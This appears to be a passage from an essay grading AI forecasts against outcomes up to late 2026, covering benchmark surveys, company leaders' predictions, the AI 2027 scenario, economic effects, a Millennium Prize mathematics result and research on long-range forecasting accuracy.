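Another group did better. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right. The timing may have helped, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's score of 24% on FrontierMath had already passed earlier respondents' median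 forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, offers a longer series of forecasts. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 (48%) came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. Counting the partial ones as half raises the success rate to 57%. The report doesn't give probabilities for its predictions, so we can't tell whether this is a good record. Getting about half right would be excellent if the forecasters had given each prediction a one in five chance, but poor if they had thought each one nearly certain.

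### Company leaders and AI 2027

By contrast, Todd found that most leaders of AI companies have been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, readers should have expected it in six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had scored five prominent public forecasts by September 2026. Only the forecast that AI would win gold at the 2025 olympiad came true. The failures include Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the boldest claims it can find, so a low success rate is expected. By July 2026, according to Narayanan, AI wrote nearly all the code at many companies, which fits Todd's rule that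 leaders' predictions come true late.

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, was also too fast overall, but it was closer than most forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated the pace at 70% to 90%, which would put AI two to five months behind the scenario 16 months after publication. If that pace continued, events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029.

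The early grade was low partly because the group had overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. They did so because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. They later decided that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had assumed for early 2025, though they add that it is still very hard to measure.

On other measures, AI moved faster than the scenario. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. According to Lifland and colleagues, AI's contribution to research was also five months ahead of the scenario in November. A single percentage for AI's overall pace relative to a scenario depends on which measures are graded and how they are weighted, and errors in opposite directions can offset each other.

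### Small effects on the economy

Forecasters have been more accurate about the economy than about capabilities. In March 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Most other forecasters also expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none.

Predicting little change is easier than predicting a benchmark score, because large economies rarely change much in a year or two. Forecasts for later years will provide a better test. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a period that ends in May 2030. The panel's median expert instead expects white-collar employment in the United States to grow 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past growth continued.

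The economic forecasts were accurate even though the capability forecasts were too low. Todd and the panel thought AI would take years longer to reach its current scores on mathematics and programming tests. AI reached them early, but the economy did not change noticeably faster. Either firms need more time to adopt AI, or those scores are a weaker measure of useful work than forecasters assumed. Slow adoption does not fully explain why the economic forecasts were accurate, because some measures of use, such as revenue and the share of work tasks that AI assists with, exceeded expectations.

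### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about famous unsolved problems. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. In 2025, the expert panel's median probabilities that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the probability rises evenly through the 2030s, it passes 50% in about 2038.

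Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified this proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The panel's median forecast was about 12 years too late, and the surveyed researchers' was about 28 years too late.

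These errors are very large, but forecasters with a late median may still have given early success some chance. If the surveyed researchers expected the same chance of success every year, a median of 2054 implies 2.3% a year, or about 4% by November 2026. Some experts on the panel came much closer than its median. The top quarter gave at least a 50% chance of success by 2030, while the bottom quarter gave 10% or less.

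Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and attributes this to having expected AI to need much longer to go from difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, to new insights. That step turned out to be quick. Few people predicted this kind of progress, but Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

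A related Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), is still open. It requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. In a saved version of the page, the forecast from only 17 people was a 26.5% chance before 2030 and a median date of December 2035. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may never count, even if a journal publishes it, because Alpöge guided the approach. It clearly meets the terms of the expert panel's question, which also covers substantial assistance from AI.

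### Forecasts made ten years or more ahead

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on forecasts of at least ten years for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that makes such forecasts itself. He learned very little, as he reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 study predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but did not define a high-IQ machine. The term might cover a program that can only do well on intelligence tests, or one that beats people at chess.

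Other old forecasts are precise but hard to check. One from 1980 predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the two sources that might settle it do not give figures for that year. Most long-range forecasters also left out probabilities, so a success rate alone would not show how good their forecasts were. Muehlhauser adds that even the most prominent studies seem to have included no plan for checking their forecasts.

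Accuracy scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline, because a forecaster can score well by making easy predictions. Few old studies collected forecasts from a simple method on the same questions. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term technology forecasts succeed less often than random guesses, but Muehlhauser does not find its model of a random guess convincing. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a later analysis of forecasts on public platforms, found too many confounding factors to reach a firm conclusion. People ask different kinds of questions about the next month than about the next decade, so differences in accuracy may come from the questions rather than the time horizon.

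The best evidence on long forecasts comes from outside AI. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked forecasters how likely certain countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored the answers once the last ones came due in 2022. They used the Brier score, for which lower is better:

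| Topic | Experts | Non-experts | Increase in error per year of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| National borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Experts on nuclear weapons were clearly better than other forecasters. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of having nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. But experts on borders had no advantage, and as forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

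The 25-year forecasts about borders scored about 0.15 on average. A forecaster who always gave the true frequency of change, 9 cases in 40, would have scored 0.17. Nobody in 1997 could have known that frequency, so even this small improvement shows some skill.

Tetlock and colleagues warn against concluding much from the results. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they had about a minute for each country. They could choose only multiples of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also picked slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. AI changes much faster, and there is no set of similar cases from which to calculate how often general AI appears. Nobody knows whether knowledge of AI improves long-range forecasts as much as knowledge of nuclear programmes did, or as little as knowledge of borders did.

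The study did find an error that AI forecasters might share. If a country has a 20% chance of going nuclear in five years and the risk stays constant, the chance is 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for five years raised their probabilities too little for the longer periods. An AI forecaster who makes this mistake would give too low a chance of AGI by 2050, relative to their chance for 2030. However, some forecasters have good reasons to think the yearly chance will fall, such as slower growth in computing, so readers can't tell from the probabilities alone which forecasters are making a mistake.

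### Old forecasts of human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI include some well-known failures, and *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises the programmer Dan Luu's argument that futurists in general have a poor record. But failed AGI forecasts are a biased sample, because until AGI exists, only forecasts whose dates have passed can be shown wrong, and all of those were too early.

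Suppose that in 1980 a hundred people predicted dates for AGI, spread evenly from 1990 to 2190, and that AGI will arrive in 2040. By 2026, 18 of the dates have passed, and all of them were too early. Another 75 are too late, but nobody can know that until 2040. A list of failed AGI predictions is therefore good evidence against the people who made them, but it is not evidence that people generally expect AGI too soon.

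The dates forecast in the main surveys have not yet arrived. Experts surveyed in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues produced a similar median of 2047, but the median had been 13 years later only a year before, so the agreement does not show that either date is right.

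The early part of each distribution is easier to test, but we can learn little from a single test. If machines do not outperform people at every task by 2027, that result will be consistent with both the 10% chance estimated in the 2023 survey and a forecast of no chance. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI can also be checked soon, but it is one prediction from one person.

### Do low benchmark forecasts mean that AGI will come early?

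People who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks may also be expecting AGI too late, since they may generally expect too little from additional computing power or better training methods. But we can't use the size of their benchmark errors to correct their AGI forecasts.

A simple method is to divide the wait people expected by the actual wait, then apply that ratio to AGI. The panel's headline date for AGI was 2050, about 24 years after it answered in spring 2026.

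| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Corrected wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed researchers on a famous mathematical problem | 29 years | Under 2 years | Under 2 years |
| Todd on a FrontierMath score of about 95% | About 5 years | About 1 year | About 5 years |
| *AI 2027*, for one year of its progress | 1 year | 1.1 to 1.4 years | 27 to 34 years |

The corrected dates run from 2027 to 2060, and the forecasting record doesn't show which correction applies to AGI. The first two rows also come from mathematics, where a program can often check answers and companies can train AI most easily.

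Such corrections are even less reliable when AGI is defined broadly, because its date then depends on the last ability AI masters. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI requires both mathematics and open-ended office work, and expects AI to master the first in 2035 and the second in 2050. If AI masters mathematics in 2026, the forecast for AGI is still 2050 unless the same progress also helps with office work. It might, since AI that is good at mathematics and programming could speed up AI research, but the forecaster would need evidence of how much, which a mathematics score does not provide.

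One could also adopt the long-run views of people with good near-term records. The 2022 tournament was a partial test of this approach. Participants' accuracy on short-run questions had no significant correlation with their estimates of several long-term risks, including risks to humanity's survival. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the rest. This result covers forecasts of harm, not AGI dates, and most of the scored questions were not about AI, so it does not rule out a link between accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks and accuracy in forecasting AGI.

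The 2025 survey is weak evidence for such a link. Its respondents forecast most research benchmarks well, and they also expected high-level machine intelligence early, with half expecting it by 2030 and 90% by 2040. But they may have forecast benchmarks well because they followed AI closely, and people may follow AI closely because they already believe it will soon be powerful. The respondents' accuracy over one year doesn't show which explanation is right.

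The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence of which group is better at forecasting AGI.
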